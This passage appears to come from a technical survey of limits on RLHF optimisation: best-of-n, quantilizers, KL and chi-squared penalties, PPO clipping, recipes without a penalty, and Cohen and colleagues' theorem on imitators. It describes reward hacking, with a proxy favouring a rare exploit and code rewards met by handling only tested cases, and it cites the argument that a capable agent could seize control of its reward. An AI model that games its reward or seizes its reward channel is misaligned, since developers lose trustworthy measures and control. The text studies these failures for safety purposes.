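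The divergences follow from the fact that F(s(x)), the output's rank, is uniform between 0 and 1 under the base. Writing u for the rank, the KL divergence is ln n plus (n − 1) times the average of ln u under best-of-n. That average is −1/n, so

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

Chi-squared is the average of w² under the base, minus 1, which equals n²/(2n − 1) − 1. The table compares the two samplers. The win rate is the chance that a sampler's output scores higher than a fresh draw from the base.

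| | Best-of-16 | Quantilizer, q = 1/16 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest density ratio | 16 | 16 |
| KL divergence (nats) | 1.84 | 2.77 |
| Chi-squared divergence | 7.3 | 15 |
| Gain if scores are normal (standard deviations) | 1.77 | 1.97 |
| Win rate against the base | 94.1% | 96.9% |

The quantilizer gains more under the same cap because all its outputs come from the top sixteenth. Best-of-16 has a 36% chance of drawing no samples from the top sixteenth, in which case it returns a worse one.

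The cap applies to a single selection. Some developers generate a text in blocks and pick the best of n candidates for each block, which gives a similar trade-off between score and KL with far fewer candidates. However, the caps multiply across blocks, so with four blocks and n = 4, a complete text can become up to 4⁴ = 256 times as likely.

### When the same output comes up twice

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) prove in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that, for discrete outputs such as texts, ln n − (n − 1)/n is only an upper bound on the KL divergence of best-of-n. Many papers treat it as the exact value.

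Their simplest example is a model with two equally likely outputs, one good and one bad. Best-of-n returns the bad one only if all n draws are bad, which has probability 1/2ⁿ. The KL divergence can't exceed ln 2, or 0.69 nats, for any n, but the formula gives 1.84 nats at n = 16, and its value grows without limit as n increases.

The formula is accurate when the n draws are almost always different. If no output has a base probability above δ, it overstates the divergence by at most 2n(n − 1)δ. With n = 16 and δ of one in a million, the error is less than 0.0005 nats. Long replies usually meet this condition, but short factual answers don't. When Beirami and colleagues tested a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters on prompts such as "What is the capital of France?", the formula already overstated the divergence at about 20 samples.

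The error won't make a developer exceed a KL budget, but it does make best-of-n look slightly worse than it is in published curves of score against KL. The true KL divergence can also be misleading. In another of the paper's examples, the model has five outputs, and the highest-scoring one has a base probability of 1 in 10,000. As n grows, the divergence soon levels off, then rises again at around n = 10,000, when that output starts to appear. A developer who saw only the plateau might conclude that extra samples no longer changed anything.

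### Win rate for each nat

Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, ask which generator has the highest win rate for a given KL divergence. The win rate is the average rank of the generator's outputs, so this is the KL-penalised problem with the rank u in place of the score. The solution has a density ratio proportional to e^(cu), where c depends on the divergence allowed.

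Best-of-n has a ratio proportional to uⁿ⁻¹ instead. Near the top rank, uⁿ⁻¹ is approximately e^(−(n−1)(1−u)), so the two curves almost coincide where most of the probability lies. The win rate of best-of-n is n/(n + 1), which Gui and colleagues calculate is always less than one percentage point below the optimum. The gap is largest at n = 2. At n = 16, the win rate is 94.12% for best-of-n and 94.13% for the optimum.

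The optimal generator at that divergence has a maximum density ratio of about 17. A KL penalty applied to ranks also caps the density ratio, because ranks, unlike raw scores, can't be arbitrarily large.

This near-optimality is specific to KL divergence. A quantilizer with the same KL divergence as best-of-16 has a lower win rate, 92.0%, but the table shows that a quantilizer with the same cap on the density ratio does better. Beirami and colleagues compare best-of-n with a sampler that keeps drawing until an output passes a fixed threshold, which is a quantilizer when scores are continuous. They also find that best-of-n has the better win rate per nat of KL divergence, but that the threshold sampler raises the score more for the same amount of computation.

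The result also assumes that the same score is used to pick the best sample and to judge the comparison. If that score were a proxy that rated confident mistakes highly, best-of-16 would still win 94.1% of comparisons, but we could not infer anything about the true objective from that win rate.

### Training a model to imitate the winner

Generating sixteen drafts takes sixteen times as much computation as generating one, so developers often train a model to directly produce the kind of output best-of-n would select. The obvious method is to fine-tune the base model on outputs selected by best-of-n. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, this reproduces the best-of-n distribution exactly, including the cap on the density ratio. In experiments by Gui and colleagues, this fine-tuning barely improved on the base model.

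They then used the losers as well. For each prompt they took the best and worst of n replies and trained the model to match the gap that best-of-n would create between them. On average, the log density ratio of the best reply exceeds that of the worst by

(n − 1) × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(n − 1)),

which is about 18 nats for n = 8. This uses the data much more efficiently, but like DPO it constrains only the ratio between the two replies and can make both less likely. In practice, the model moved probability towards very long replies.

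Their final method, BoNBoN, adds the two losses, so the winners have to stay likely. On dialogue and summarisation tasks with a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, it reached high win rates with little change in length. DPO and a related method drifted much further to reach similar win rates, and in some cases nearly doubled the average reply length. The estimated KL divergence often did not reflect these changes in length.

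None of this shows that the trained model stays within the cap. Gui and colleagues measured the average KL divergence and the average length, which don't determine the largest density ratio. A small training error can break the cap. Suppose a model imitates best-of-16 in 99% of its replies and otherwise gives one odd reply that the base model would give once in a billion. The fine-tuning loss is then only about 0.01 nats above its minimum, but the odd reply is ten million times as likely as under the base model.

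Repeating the process loosens the cap even if every imitation is perfect. If a developer trains a model to imitate best-of-16, then trains again on the best of every 16 outputs from that model, the cap relative to the original base model is 16² = 256. After five rounds it is 16⁵, or about a million.

### What n costs when the reward model is wrong

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, examine how errors in the proxy affect best-of-n. They fix a prompt and compare the average true reward of best-of-n with that of any better generator π* the developer might wish to match. The difference is the shortfall, or regret. Let ε be the proxy's root-mean-square error on the base's outputs, R the range of the rewards, and C the average density ratio under π*, as in the analysis of χPO. Up to constant factors,

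shortfall ≤ R × C × ln(R/ε)/n + ε√n.

The 1/n term reflects the risk that none of the n drafts is as good as an output from π*, which shrinks as n grows. The other term comes from the chi-squared error bound. The density ratio is at most n, so the chi-squared divergence is below n and the average error on the selected outputs is at most ε√n.

The best n balances the two, making the shortfall proportional to ε^(2/3), ignoring logarithms. No method that relies on the proxy can guarantee a shortfall much below ε√C, so there is room to improve on best-of-n. If a better reward model reduces ε eightfold, the best possible guarantee improves eightfold, but the best-of-n guarantee improves only fourfold.

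Huang and colleagues prove that the ε√n term is real by constructing problems in which best-of-n does this badly. In the simplest version, the base has three outputs. Take n = 100 and ε = 0.05:

| Output | Base probability | True reward | Proxy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dull | 0.895 | 0 | 0 |
| Good | 0.1 | 1 | 0.89 |
| Flawed | 0.005 | 0.5 | 1 |

The proxy overrates the flawed output by half a point, but that output is so rare that the root-mean-square error is only 0.05. Best-of-100 draws it at least once 39% of the time and always selects it when it does. On average, this loses about 0.2 points compared with always giving the good output.

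For n = 400, the construction makes the flawed output four times rarer and worth nothing, which leaves ε unchanged and doubles the loss. The flawed output has a base probability of 1/(2n), so the construction uses a different problem for each n. The theorem therefore doesn't imply that the loss keeps growing with n in any one problem. With the table's numbers held fixed, a developer who drew a million samples would always get the flawed output, but would lose only 0.5 points. If the developer knows only ε, however, the loss they can't rule out keeps growing with n until it reaches the full range of the rewards.

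### A rejection sampler with a chi-squared penalty

Best-of-n uses one number to decide both how hard to search and how far to trust the proxy. Huang and colleagues separate the two. Their sampler, InferenceTimePessimism, draws from the optimum of a chi-squared penalty without any training. The developer chooses a penalty weight β, which is twice the λ used earlier because their chi-squared includes a factor of one half. The sampler then works as follows:

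1. Draw n outputs from the base and score them.
2. Find the cutoff a for which the average of (s − a)/β over the n outputs is 1, counting negative values as zero. For each output, this quantity estimates the density ratio it should have.
3. Calculate M = (R − a)/β, the ratio of an output with the highest possible score, R.
4. Draw outputs one at a time and accept each with probability equal to its ratio divided by M. Return the first one accepted.
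5. If n outputs pass without an acceptance, return one more draw from the base.

For the three replies with scores of 0, 0.5 and 1 and β = 0.5, the cutoff approaches −0.25 and the ratios are 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5. The sampler accepts a plain reply 20% of the time and a hedged one 60%, and it always accepts a confident one. This reproduces the chi-squared optimum found earlier and needs an average of 2.5 drafts per reply.

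Rejection sampling is impractical for a KL penalty because it needs roughly as many drafts as the largest density ratio. With scores between 0 and 1 and a penalty weight of 0.05, it can need 485 million drafts under KL, but only about 21 under this chi-squared penalty.

Once n exceeds roughly R/β, times a logarithm, the guarantee no longer depends on it:

shortfall ≤ ε√C + βC + ε²/β, up to constant factors.

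Setting β = ε/√C makes this proportional to ε√C, the best guarantee possible. The developer has to know ε and C to choose that weight, and both can differ from prompt to prompt. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that, even with this guarantee, quality may fall as n grows if it starts above the bound, but it can't fall below the bound.

They tested the sampler on school and university questions with several small open models, choosing among about 20,000 stored answers per question. The table gives Mistral-7B's percentage change in accuracy relative to the base on two sets of maths problems, GSM8K and the harder MATH. Each column is a reward model, ordered from smallest to largest.

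| Task and method | OASST | Gemma-RM | Llama-RM | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, chi-squared sampler | 4.2 | 25.4 | 57.3 | 53.2 |
| GSM8K, best-of-8,192 | −12.1 | 22.5 | 58.3 | 63.7 |
| MATH, chi-squared sampler | 10.3 | 46.2 | 129.6 | 91.4 |
| MATH, best-of-8,192 | −20.1 | 47.5 | 133.1 | 102.1 |

With the weakest reward model, best-of-n did worse than the base model and the sampler did slightly better. With the strongest, best-of-n was clearly ahead on GSM8K, where the standard errors are about two points. Many of the other differences, for this base model and the others, are too small to distinguish from noise.

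The comparison also favours the sampler, which used the best β for each case, while best-of-n used n = 8,192 throughout. Huang and colleagues report that best-of-n performs about as well as the sampler when n is well chosen. They think this is because the answers are either right or wrong. In that setting, the ideal generator makes every right answer more likely by the same factor, and they prove that tuned best-of-n is close to optimal for such a target. They expect a larger difference on tasks with finer grades of quality, which these experiments don't test.

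### Comparisons instead of average reward

Block, who worked on that paper, returned to the question a year later. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) concludes that best-of-n is optimal, up to a logarithmic factor, when n is well chosen. The two papers reach different conclusions because they measure different things.

Performance is now the win rate against the base model under the true reward, instead of the average true reward. The proxy's error, e, is how often the proxy and the true reward disagree about which of two random base outputs is better, with half weight when only one of them scores the outputs equally. They argue that this fits practice better, because developers usually train reward models on comparisons, which don't fix a scale for the reward. Doubling every proxy score changes the proxy's squared error but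 not which output best-of-n selects.

They also replace C with the excess of π* over a cap of M, meaning the amount of its probability that lies above M times the base's. Under these definitions, and up to constants,

shortfall in win rate ≤ n × e × ln(1/e) + (excess of π* over a cap of n/ln(1/e)).

No method can guarantee less than the minimum, over all M, of M × e plus the excess over M. Best-of-n with the right n achieves this minimum, apart from the logarithms.

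The 2025 construction does not apply here because a win rate ignores how much worse the losing output is. A slightly worse reply and a disastrous one each count as one loss. Sriraman and Block prove that a small e gives no general guarantee about the average true reward, so their theorem does not contradict the earlier one. Which theorem matters depends on whether the developer cares how bad failures are or only how often they happen.

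Too large an n still causes reward hacking under the new measure, because the bound contains n × e. They propose drawing n outputs, ranking them and picking one at random from the top n/M. This is a quantilizer with q = 1/M, which they derive from a penalty on the excess over M. The density ratio stays below M however many samples the developer draws. The bound on the shortfall becomes M × e, plus the excess over M, plus 1/n, so drawing more samples can only tighten it.

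The paper also shows that the chi-squared sampler's win-rate shortfall can be arbitrarily many times larger than this quantilizer's, even with the best β. The sampler's choices depend on the sizes of the proxy scores, which comparisons do not determine. The paper contains no experiments, and the developer still has to choose M.

### A rare exploit

The example from the discussion of caps shows how much the choice of measure matters. The ordinary output has a base probability of 0.899, a proxy score of 0 and a true value of 0. The good output has a base probability of 0.1, a proxy score of 1 and a true value of 1, and the exploit has a base probability of 0.001, a proxy score of 5 and a true value of −10. Best-of-n returns the exploit whenever it appears among the n samples, which happens with probability 1 − 0.999ⁿ.

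| n | Probability of exploit | Average proxy score | Average true value | Win rate by true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.11 | 0.09 | 50% |
| 4 | 0.4% | 0.36 | 0.30 | 62% |
| 16 | 1.6% | 0.88 | 0.64 | 84% |
| 22 | 2.2% | 0.99 | 0.66 | 88% |
| 38 | 3.7% | 1.13 | 0.57 | 91% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 1.38 | −0.05 | 86% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 3.53 | −5.96 | 35% |

Best-of-16 makes the exploit almost 16 times as likely, close to the cap, but the exploit still appears in only 1.6% of outputs. The average true value peaks at n = 22 and falls below the base's at n = 87. The win rate peaks later, at n = 38. At n = 100, best-of-n still wins 86% of comparisons against the base despite its lower average true value, so a developer who tracked only the win rate would think the system was successful.

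The proxy ranks only 0.2% of pairs incorrectly, but its root-mean-square error is 0.47, which is large compared with the one-point difference between a good output and an ordinary one.

Tuned best-of-n reaches a true value of 0.66 here, while the chi-squared penalty reaches at most 0.48 because its result depends on the exploit's inflated score of 5. A quantilizer that draws 1,600 outputs and picks at random from the top 100 does better than both, with an average true value of 0.82, and returns the exploit 1.6% of the time. Keeping only the best of the same 1,600 outputs would return the exploit 80% of the time.

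## Limits on each training step, and training without a penalty to the base

Best-of-n and quantilizers limit how much more likely an output can become than it was under the base. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the standard algorithm in RLHF, also limits a density ratio, but it compares the generator with its own version from a few updates earlier, not with the base. This slows the drift from the base but does not limit the total drift.

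### How clipping works

Generating replies is slow, so developers want to make several updates from each batch. Every update makes the batch a poorer sample of what the generator would now write, and too many updates can wreck the generator. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, dealt with this by removing the reward for moving too far on old samples. Each round of PPO has four steps:

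1. The current generator, π_old, writes a batch of replies.
2. The trainer scores the replies and gives each token an advantage, A, which is positive if things went better than expected and negative if they went worse.
3. The trainer updates the generator several times on this batch. For each token it computes r, the new probability divided by the probability under π_old, and maximises the smaller of r × A and clip(r) × A. The clip function moves any ratio outside the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε to the nearer end of that range. A common choice of ε is 0.2.
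4. The updated generator becomes π_old, and the next round begins.

Suppose a token starts with a probability of 0.10 and has an advantage of 1. Raising its probability to 0.12 increases the objective from 1 to 1.2. Raising it further to 0.15 adds nothing, because the clipped value stays at 1.2. If an update lowers the probability to 0.07, the objective uses the unclipped value of 0.7 because it is the smaller one, so training still pushes the probability back up.

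At the start of a round every ratio is 1, so clipping has no effect on the first update. Clipping matters only when the developer reuses a batch, or when the sampling and training programs compute different probabilities for the same output.

Schulman and colleagues tested their method on seven simulated robot tasks, scaling scores so that random behaviour gets 0 and the best result gets 1. The method averaged 0.82 with clipping at ε = 0.2 and −0.39 without clipping. The best KL penalty, which also measured divergence from the previous version, averaged 0.74.

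Some of the confusion arises because some formulas contain both comparisons. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a variant of PPO, sets a reply's advantage by comparing its score with those of other replies to the same prompt. Its objective includes a clipped ratio to the previous version and a separate KL penalty to the base, which a developer can remove while keeping the clipping.

### Why clipping is not a cap

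Clipping doesn't reliably limit the ratio even within one round. In *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization*, Wang, He and colleagues (2019) measured ratios above 4 on almost all their benchmark tasks, although the upper clipping limit was 1.2.

The reason is that clipping removes only the token's own contribution to the gradient. All tokens share the same network, so updates that favour other tokens can move a clipped token's ratio further outside the clipping range. Wang and colleagues prove that a small enough step will do this whenever the combined gradient points towards a more extreme ratio. Among more than a million samples, that condition held 25% to 45% of the time, depending on the task. The experiments did not use language models, but language models share parameters across tokens in the same way.

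Clipping also ignores actions outside the batch. Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the batch contains only the first. If an update changes the probabilities to 0.5, 0.5 and 0, the sampled token's ratio is exactly 1, but the KL divergence from the old distribution to the new one is infinite.

### Small steps add up

Even a perfectly enforced cap on the change in each round would not limit the total drift. If a token's probability can rise by a factor of 1.2 per round, a token that starts at one in a thousand can reach 0.6% after 10 rounds, 3.8% after 20 and certainty after 38. A token that starts at one in a million can reach certainty after 76. The ratios also multiply across the tokens in a single reply.

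KL divergence from the starting point can grow faster than the number of training rounds. In one robot task, Schulman and colleagues measured a divergence of about 0.02 nats after the first round. For a normally distributed action with a fixed spread, this corresponds to shifting the average by 0.2 standard deviations. A hundred such shifts in the same direction move the average by 20 standard deviations. Because divergence grows with the square of this distance, the total is 200 nats. If the shifts were in random directions, the expected total would be only 2 nats. A steady objective keeps pushing in the same direction, which fits the roughly quadratic growth that Gao and colleagues saw without a penalty.

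There is a theory behind limiting each round, but its guarantee concerns the score. Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, prove that

gain in average score ≥ gain estimated from the old samples − 2R × T(T − 1) × D².

Here R is the largest absolute score, T is the maximum number of tokens, and D is the largest total variation between the old and new next-token distributions at any position. With scores between −1 and 1 and replies of 1,000 tokens, a D of 0.0001 limits the last term to 0.02. A D of 0.001 raises it to 2, the full range of the score, and the guarantee becomes useless. (Qi and colleagues also give a bound based on the average shift, which suits long replies better.)

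The region where such a bound holds is called a trust region. Staying inside it helps each version of the generator score better than the one before. If the score is a flawed proxy, a long series of reliable improvements can still lead the generator to exploit the score's flaws in the worst way.

### Dropping the penalty for checkable answers

The KL penalty is therefore the only term in GRPO that refers to the base, and developers have gradually weakened it. Lambert recounts in *Lecture 10* that in the first work on RLHF for language models, researchers chose a target divergence and adjusted the penalty weight by up to 2% at a time to keep the divergence at that target. Developers later settled on a small fixed weight. Many recipes for reasoning models, whose outputs a program can score by checking a mathematical answer or running code, have no KL term.

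*DAPO* (2025), an influential paper from ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong, removes the penalty. It argues that RLHF aims to adjust a model's behaviour without moving far from the initial model, but a model that learns to write long chains of reasoning may have to move far, so the restriction "is not necessary". It also replaces the reward model with a rule that gives 1 for a correct final answer and −1 otherwise, because reward models are prone to reward hacking.

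A Qwen2.5 model with 32 billion parameters trained this way reached 50% on AIME 2024, a set of competition problems, compared with 30% for plain GRPO. The published breakdown divides this gain among five other changes and does not list the removal of the penalty. The recipe therefore works without a penalty, but we don't know whether removing it helped. *UloRL* (2025), a recipe for very long outputs, followed *DAPO* in omitting the penalty.

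Lambert reports that training without the penalty has spread to models that use tools. The developers of GLM-5 removed the penalty "to accelerate RL improvement", and the recipes for Kimi K2 to K3 have neither a penalty nor a reference model. For TMax, an agent that works in a computer terminal, he and his colleagues found that a small penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so they set its weight to zero.

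All of this evidence comes from groups that publish their recipes. According to *DAPO*, OpenAI concealed key technical details in its post on the o1 model, and DeepSeek did the same in its report on R1. Outsiders can't infer from these recipes how a closed laboratory constrains its models.

### Moving the reference

Nvidia's *Scaling Up RL* (2025) argues for keeping a small penalty. It says that removing the penalty suits raw base models, which have to change a lot, whereas its training started from a 1.5-billion-parameter model that could already reason coherently. A penalty with a weight of 0.0001 helped keep the outputs varied and the training stable.

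But a fixed reference eventually hindered training. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes the same problem in ProRL, a related recipe, where training with a fixed reference stalls after a few hundred steps because the accumulated KL outweighs the reward. Both recipes therefore periodically replace the reference with a recent copy of the generator and restart the optimiser.

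The survey's formula suggests how even a penalty weight of 0.0001 could stall training. The penalty pushes a sampled token's probability back up with a strength of β × (p_ref/π − 1), where β is the penalty weight and p_ref and π are the token's probabilities under the reference and the model being trained. If training has made a token 10,000 times rarer than under the reference, that strength is about 1, equal to the push from an answer one standard deviation above its group's average. Such tokens are rarely sampled, but a long run samples so many tokens that some could appear.

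Resetting the reference weakens the original constraint by an amount we can calculate in the ideal case. The optimum under a penalty of weight λ is proportional to p₀(x) × exp(s(x)/λ). If this optimum becomes the new reference and the developer trains again with the same scores, the next optimum includes the factor exp(s(x)/λ) twice. After m stages, the generator is proportional to

p₀(x) × exp(m × s(x)/λ),

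which is the optimum for a single penalty to the original base with weight λ/m. Four stages are equivalent to one stage with a quarter of the penalty. With enough resets, the penalty only controls the pace of the drift, much as clipping does.

Nvidia's model improved on its starting point by 14.7% on mathematics, 13.9% on coding and 54.8% on logic puzzles. The clearest evidence that resets help comes from early in training, when performance on held-out problems began to decline, then improved after a reset that left other settings unchanged. Restarting the optimiser may have contributed to that improvement. Later resets coincided with changes to the data, the reward or the number of samples.

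### Drift from the sampler

Lambert describes regularisation returning in 2026 in a form that doesn't involve the base. Large training systems use one program to generate replies quickly and another to compute updates. Even with identical parameters, the two programs assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. *Predictive Divergence Masks for LLM RL* (2026) identifies this mismatch as a source of instability, because the generator then learns from samples drawn from a slightly different distribution than the one being trained.

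Agents make the problem worse because they may act for more than 20 turns, and some systems keep updating the model during an episode. Lambert reports that instability in the TMax runs was absent below 5 turns and grew once episodes passed 10.

Ratios measure this mismatch poorly. If the sampler gives a token a probability of 0.00001 and the trainer gives it 0.00002, the ratio is 2 before any learning. Qi and colleagues point out that PPO's clipped ratio is a one-sample estimate of total variation, and a very noisy one when the vocabulary is large. PPO clips an increase from 0.0001 to 0.01 because the ratio is 100, although the token's probability rises by only about 1 percentage point. It permits a drop of 19 percentage points, from 0.99 to 0.80, because the ratio is 0.81.

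*DAPO* dealt with part of this by raising the upper clipping limit from 1.2 to 1.28. Under the old limit, a token at 1% could rise only to 1.2%, while one at 90% had no effective limit. Qi and colleagues instead estimate the divergence between the two distributions and ignore a token's gradient when the divergence is too large and the update would increase it. They report more stable training and better results than GRPO. *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL* (2026) describes one version of the rule as a limit on the absolute change in the sampled token's probability. According to Lambert, GLM-5 and Kimi K3 also discard gradients from tokens on which the sampler and trainer disagree too much, though they still use ratios to measure the disagreement.

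A limit on absolute change is suited to keeping training stable, but it has the same weakness as a limit on total variation. If each update may change a token's probability by up to 0.1, a token with a probability of one in a million can reach 10% in a single update.

### Forgetting without a penalty

Removing the penalty might be expected to erase old skills. The experiments so far suggest that reinforcement learning preserves them fairly well without it.

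Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions or tool use, and a robot model on picking up a can. They compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning (GRPO) that rewarded only success and had no KL penalty. For the language model, they measured forgetting on six benchmarks of unrelated abilities. They trained dozens of models with different settings to compare the two methods at equal performance on the new task. Reinforcement learning left the old abilities almost unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning weakened them as it improved performance on the new task.

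To find out why, they built a task small enough to train a network on to completion. They first trained the network to recognise digits and items of clothing, then only to tell even digits from odd ones. Any even label counted as correct for an even digit, so many different distributions solved the task perfectly. Whichever training method they used, the amount the network forgot about clothing followed the same curve when plotted against KL(p₀‖π) measured on the digits. The R² of 0.96 that Lambert quotes comes from this task; in the language models, it was 0.71.

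KL(π‖p₀) predicted forgetting nearly as well, with an R² of 0.93. The R² was 0.80 for total variation and at most 0.58 for the size of the change in the network's weights. Shenfeld and colleagues also calculated which correct labels would keep the network closest to the base. Supervised training on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did, so the benefit came from the distribution the network learned rather than from the algorithm.

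Reinforcement learning tends to find a solution close to the base model, as the idealised training path does, while supervised fine-tuning pulls the generator towards outputs from another source, however far they are from its own. When Shenfeld and colleagues trained a model only on its own correct answers, without penalising the wrong ones, the results resembled those of GRPO.

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, independently found the same difference in Llama and Qwen models with up to 8 billion parameters. They trained each model on instruction following, general knowledge or arithmetic puzzles and tested it on the other tasks, plus mathematics and two safety benchmarks. The table shows the gain on the trained task and the average drop on the others, in percentage points. A negative drop is an improvement.

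| Model | Trained on | Supervised: gain | Supervised: drop | GRPO: gain | GRPO: drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | Instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 8B | Knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 8B | Arithmetic | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 7B | Instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B | Knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B | Arithmetic | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

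They also ran GRPO with a KL weight of 0.05 and without a KL penalty. The balance of gains and drops was similar in every case except Llama models trained on instruction following. Supervised fine-tuning improved greatly when the model generated fresh training examples at the start of each pass over the data, which again suggests that the model's own samples are the cause.

Chen and colleagues disagree with Shenfeld and colleagues' *RL's Razor* on one point, because in their experiments the link between forgetting and KL from the base did not always hold. The finding that models forget less under reinforcement learning is therefore better established than the claim that KL determines how much they forget. Shenfeld and colleagues say that they have no mechanism for the link and have not tested it on the largest models.

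### Is a reliable checker enough?

For a task such as competition mathematics, the case for dropping the penalty is good. If the checker is right about every answer, the proxy has no errors to exploit, and a penalty mostly discourages correct answers that the base rarely gives. Lambert considers checkable rewards much less prone to overoptimisation than reward models, and the results on forgetting suggest that the side effects are modest.

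However, a checker is reliable only for the properties it checks. *DAPO*'s rule gives the same reward to a clear solution and an unreadable one if both end in the right number. In Nvidia's coding tasks, the reward is the fraction of tests passed, so a program that handles only the tested cases gets the full reward.

Some unrewarded qualities did get worse in these runs. *DAPO* describes gibberish and repeated words in overlong replies, and Nvidia's model began repeating its answers without stopping. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO for LLM* (2025) warns that a model trained without the penalty may drift into incoherent or irrelevant outputs, but it does not measure this.

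These failures are weak evidence for the penalty, since Nvidia's model had one. A stronger one might have prevented the repetition, but the developers instead penalised replies that did not end properly. *DAPO* changed how it weighted long replies. Both fixes targeted faults that someone had noticed, partly because they affected the length of the replies. A loss of candour or stylistic variety might change neither length nor accuracy, and then nobody would know to add a term for it.

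The comparison by Chen and colleagues comes closest to testing this, and it favours dropping the penalty except for instruction following in Llama models. That is also the task where the checker leaves the most unscored, since a typical check might count the paragraphs without assessing their content. The comparison measures only benchmark accuracy after two passes over the training data, in models with at most 8 billion parameters. A better test would train for much longer with and without the penalty, then take generators with equal scores and compare them on qualities that neither the reward nor the usual benchmarks measure.

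## When the base distribution is itself an imperfect model

Every limit described so far measures distance from the base distribution, p₀. But developers usually trust p₀ only because it imitates something they already trust, such as the behaviour of certain people. If the imitation is imperfect, a generator can stay close to p₀ and still do things those people would never do. Cohen and colleagues argue that a KL limit can fail in this way even if everyone in the training data is trustworthy.

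### Closeness does not carry over

Let τ be the distribution of the trusted people's behaviour. A developer who limits KL(π‖p₀) in the hope of also limiting KL(π‖τ) may fail, even though p₀ resembles τ, because KL divergence does not obey the triangle inequality. Ordinary distances do obey it, so two towns that are each within 10 miles of a third are at most 20 miles apart.

Cohen and colleagues prove this with a two-outcome example. Suppose the trusted people (τ) never press a certain button, an imitator (p₀) presses it 0.5% of the time, and the generator (π) copies the imitator exactly. KL(π‖p₀) is then zero and KL(τ‖p₀) is only 0.005 nats, but KL(π‖τ) is infinite. Optimisation can make matters worse, since a limit of 1 nat on KL(π‖p₀) would let the generator press the button 30% of the time.

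Training an imitator reduces KL(τ‖p₀), which is the wrong direction for this purpose. The usual method, behavioural cloning, maximises the average log probability of the actions people took. *Control-Aware Command Generation for Asynchronous Control and Action Inference with Vision-Based Policies* (2026) notes that this is equivalent to minimising the KL divergence from the expert to the imitator. This direction is mode-covering, so an imitator is penalised very little for giving some probability to actions people never took.

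A developer can't minimise KL(p₀‖τ) instead, because that requires knowing the probabilities under τ, and demonstrations are only samples from it. *Learning safe, constrained policies via imitation learning* (2025) points out that we can use demonstrations to calculate the divergence from the expert to a policy, but not the reverse.

### Simple behaviour in new situations

With more data, the imitator would learn not to press a button that the demonstrator always could have pressed but never did. Cohen and colleagues are more concerned with situations that the data do not contain.

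They study an idealised Bayesian imitator. It starts with many hypotheses about how the trusted people behave, reweights them by Bayes' rule as it observes those people, and predicts with the weighted average. They use a version called Solomonoff induction, which no computer can run exactly. Its hypotheses are all possible prediction programs, and an n-bit program has a prior weight of 2⁻ⁿ.

When an event happens for the first time, the data so far fit two hypotheses equally well: that people will carry on as usual, and that people carry on as usual until this event and then never speak again. The second hypothesis takes a longer program to express and so has less weight, but the imitator must still give silence some probability, however many talkative people it has observed.

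The same reasoning applies to a program that switches to maximising the proxy objective. Let E be an event that has just occurred for the first time, U the proxy objective and v any score below the best achievable, as predicted by the imitator's own model of its environment. The theorem states that some generator has an expected score above v and satisfies

KL(π‖p₀) < K(E) + K(U) + K(v × P) + d bits.

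Here K is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes something, and P is the probability the model gave to the history so far. The constant d covers the code for a search, Bayes' rule and a few conditional statements. (The paper divides the bound by log 2, which is looser in nats than its proof requires.)

The proof has four steps:

1. For each of the imitator's hypotheses, write a second program that behaves identically until E happens, then searches for a policy with a score above v and follows it.
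2. The second program is at most Δ bits longer, where Δ is the right side of the bound. Its prior weight is therefore at least 2^−Δ times that of the first.
3. The two programs make the same predictions until E, so the data do not change the ratio of their weights.
4. The switching programs therefore hold at least 2^−Δ of the total weight. After E, the imitator gives every sequence of actions at least 2^−Δ times the probability that the high-scoring policy gives it. The log-ratio can never exceed Δ bits, so its average, the KL divergence, can't either.

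If Δ were 20 bits, a divergence budget of 13.9 nats would be enough. The divergence required does not depend on how long the generator then pursues the objective. The generator could also copy the imitator exactly until E, which adds no divergence, and use its whole budget afterwards.

More training data helps very little. It can make E harder to describe, because the simplest events will already have happened. But Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet happened grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity, including ln t and ln ln t. Their proof uses events of the form "it is now step T". After a million steps, for example, step 1,048,576 has not yet happened, and "2 to the power of 20" describes it briefly.

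That result covers only K(E). The term K(v × P) may also grow, because specifying a number as small as 2⁻ᴺ takes roughly log₂ N bits. A history a thousand times longer might therefore add about 10 bits, or 7 nats, to the bound. The safe budget would still grow only logarithmically. The simplest future events may also be so far away that a short-lived agent never reaches them.

The theorem proves only that a high-scoring generator exists within the budget, not that training would find it. This is a cause for concern only if a near-maximal score is dangerous, which the theorem does not prove. Cohen and colleagues take that premise from other work, which argues that a capable agent could maximise its reward by seizing control of how the reward is determined.

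### A teacher that learned to say nothing

Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument with Mixtral-8x7B, a language model trained only to predict text. Mixtral wrote a student's side of a conversation and was also the base distribution for the teacher's side, which a generator trained by reinforcement learning wrote. A separate model scored the sentiment of each student reply from 0 to 1, and the generator's reward was the sum of those scores. Each conversation ended at 256 tokens.

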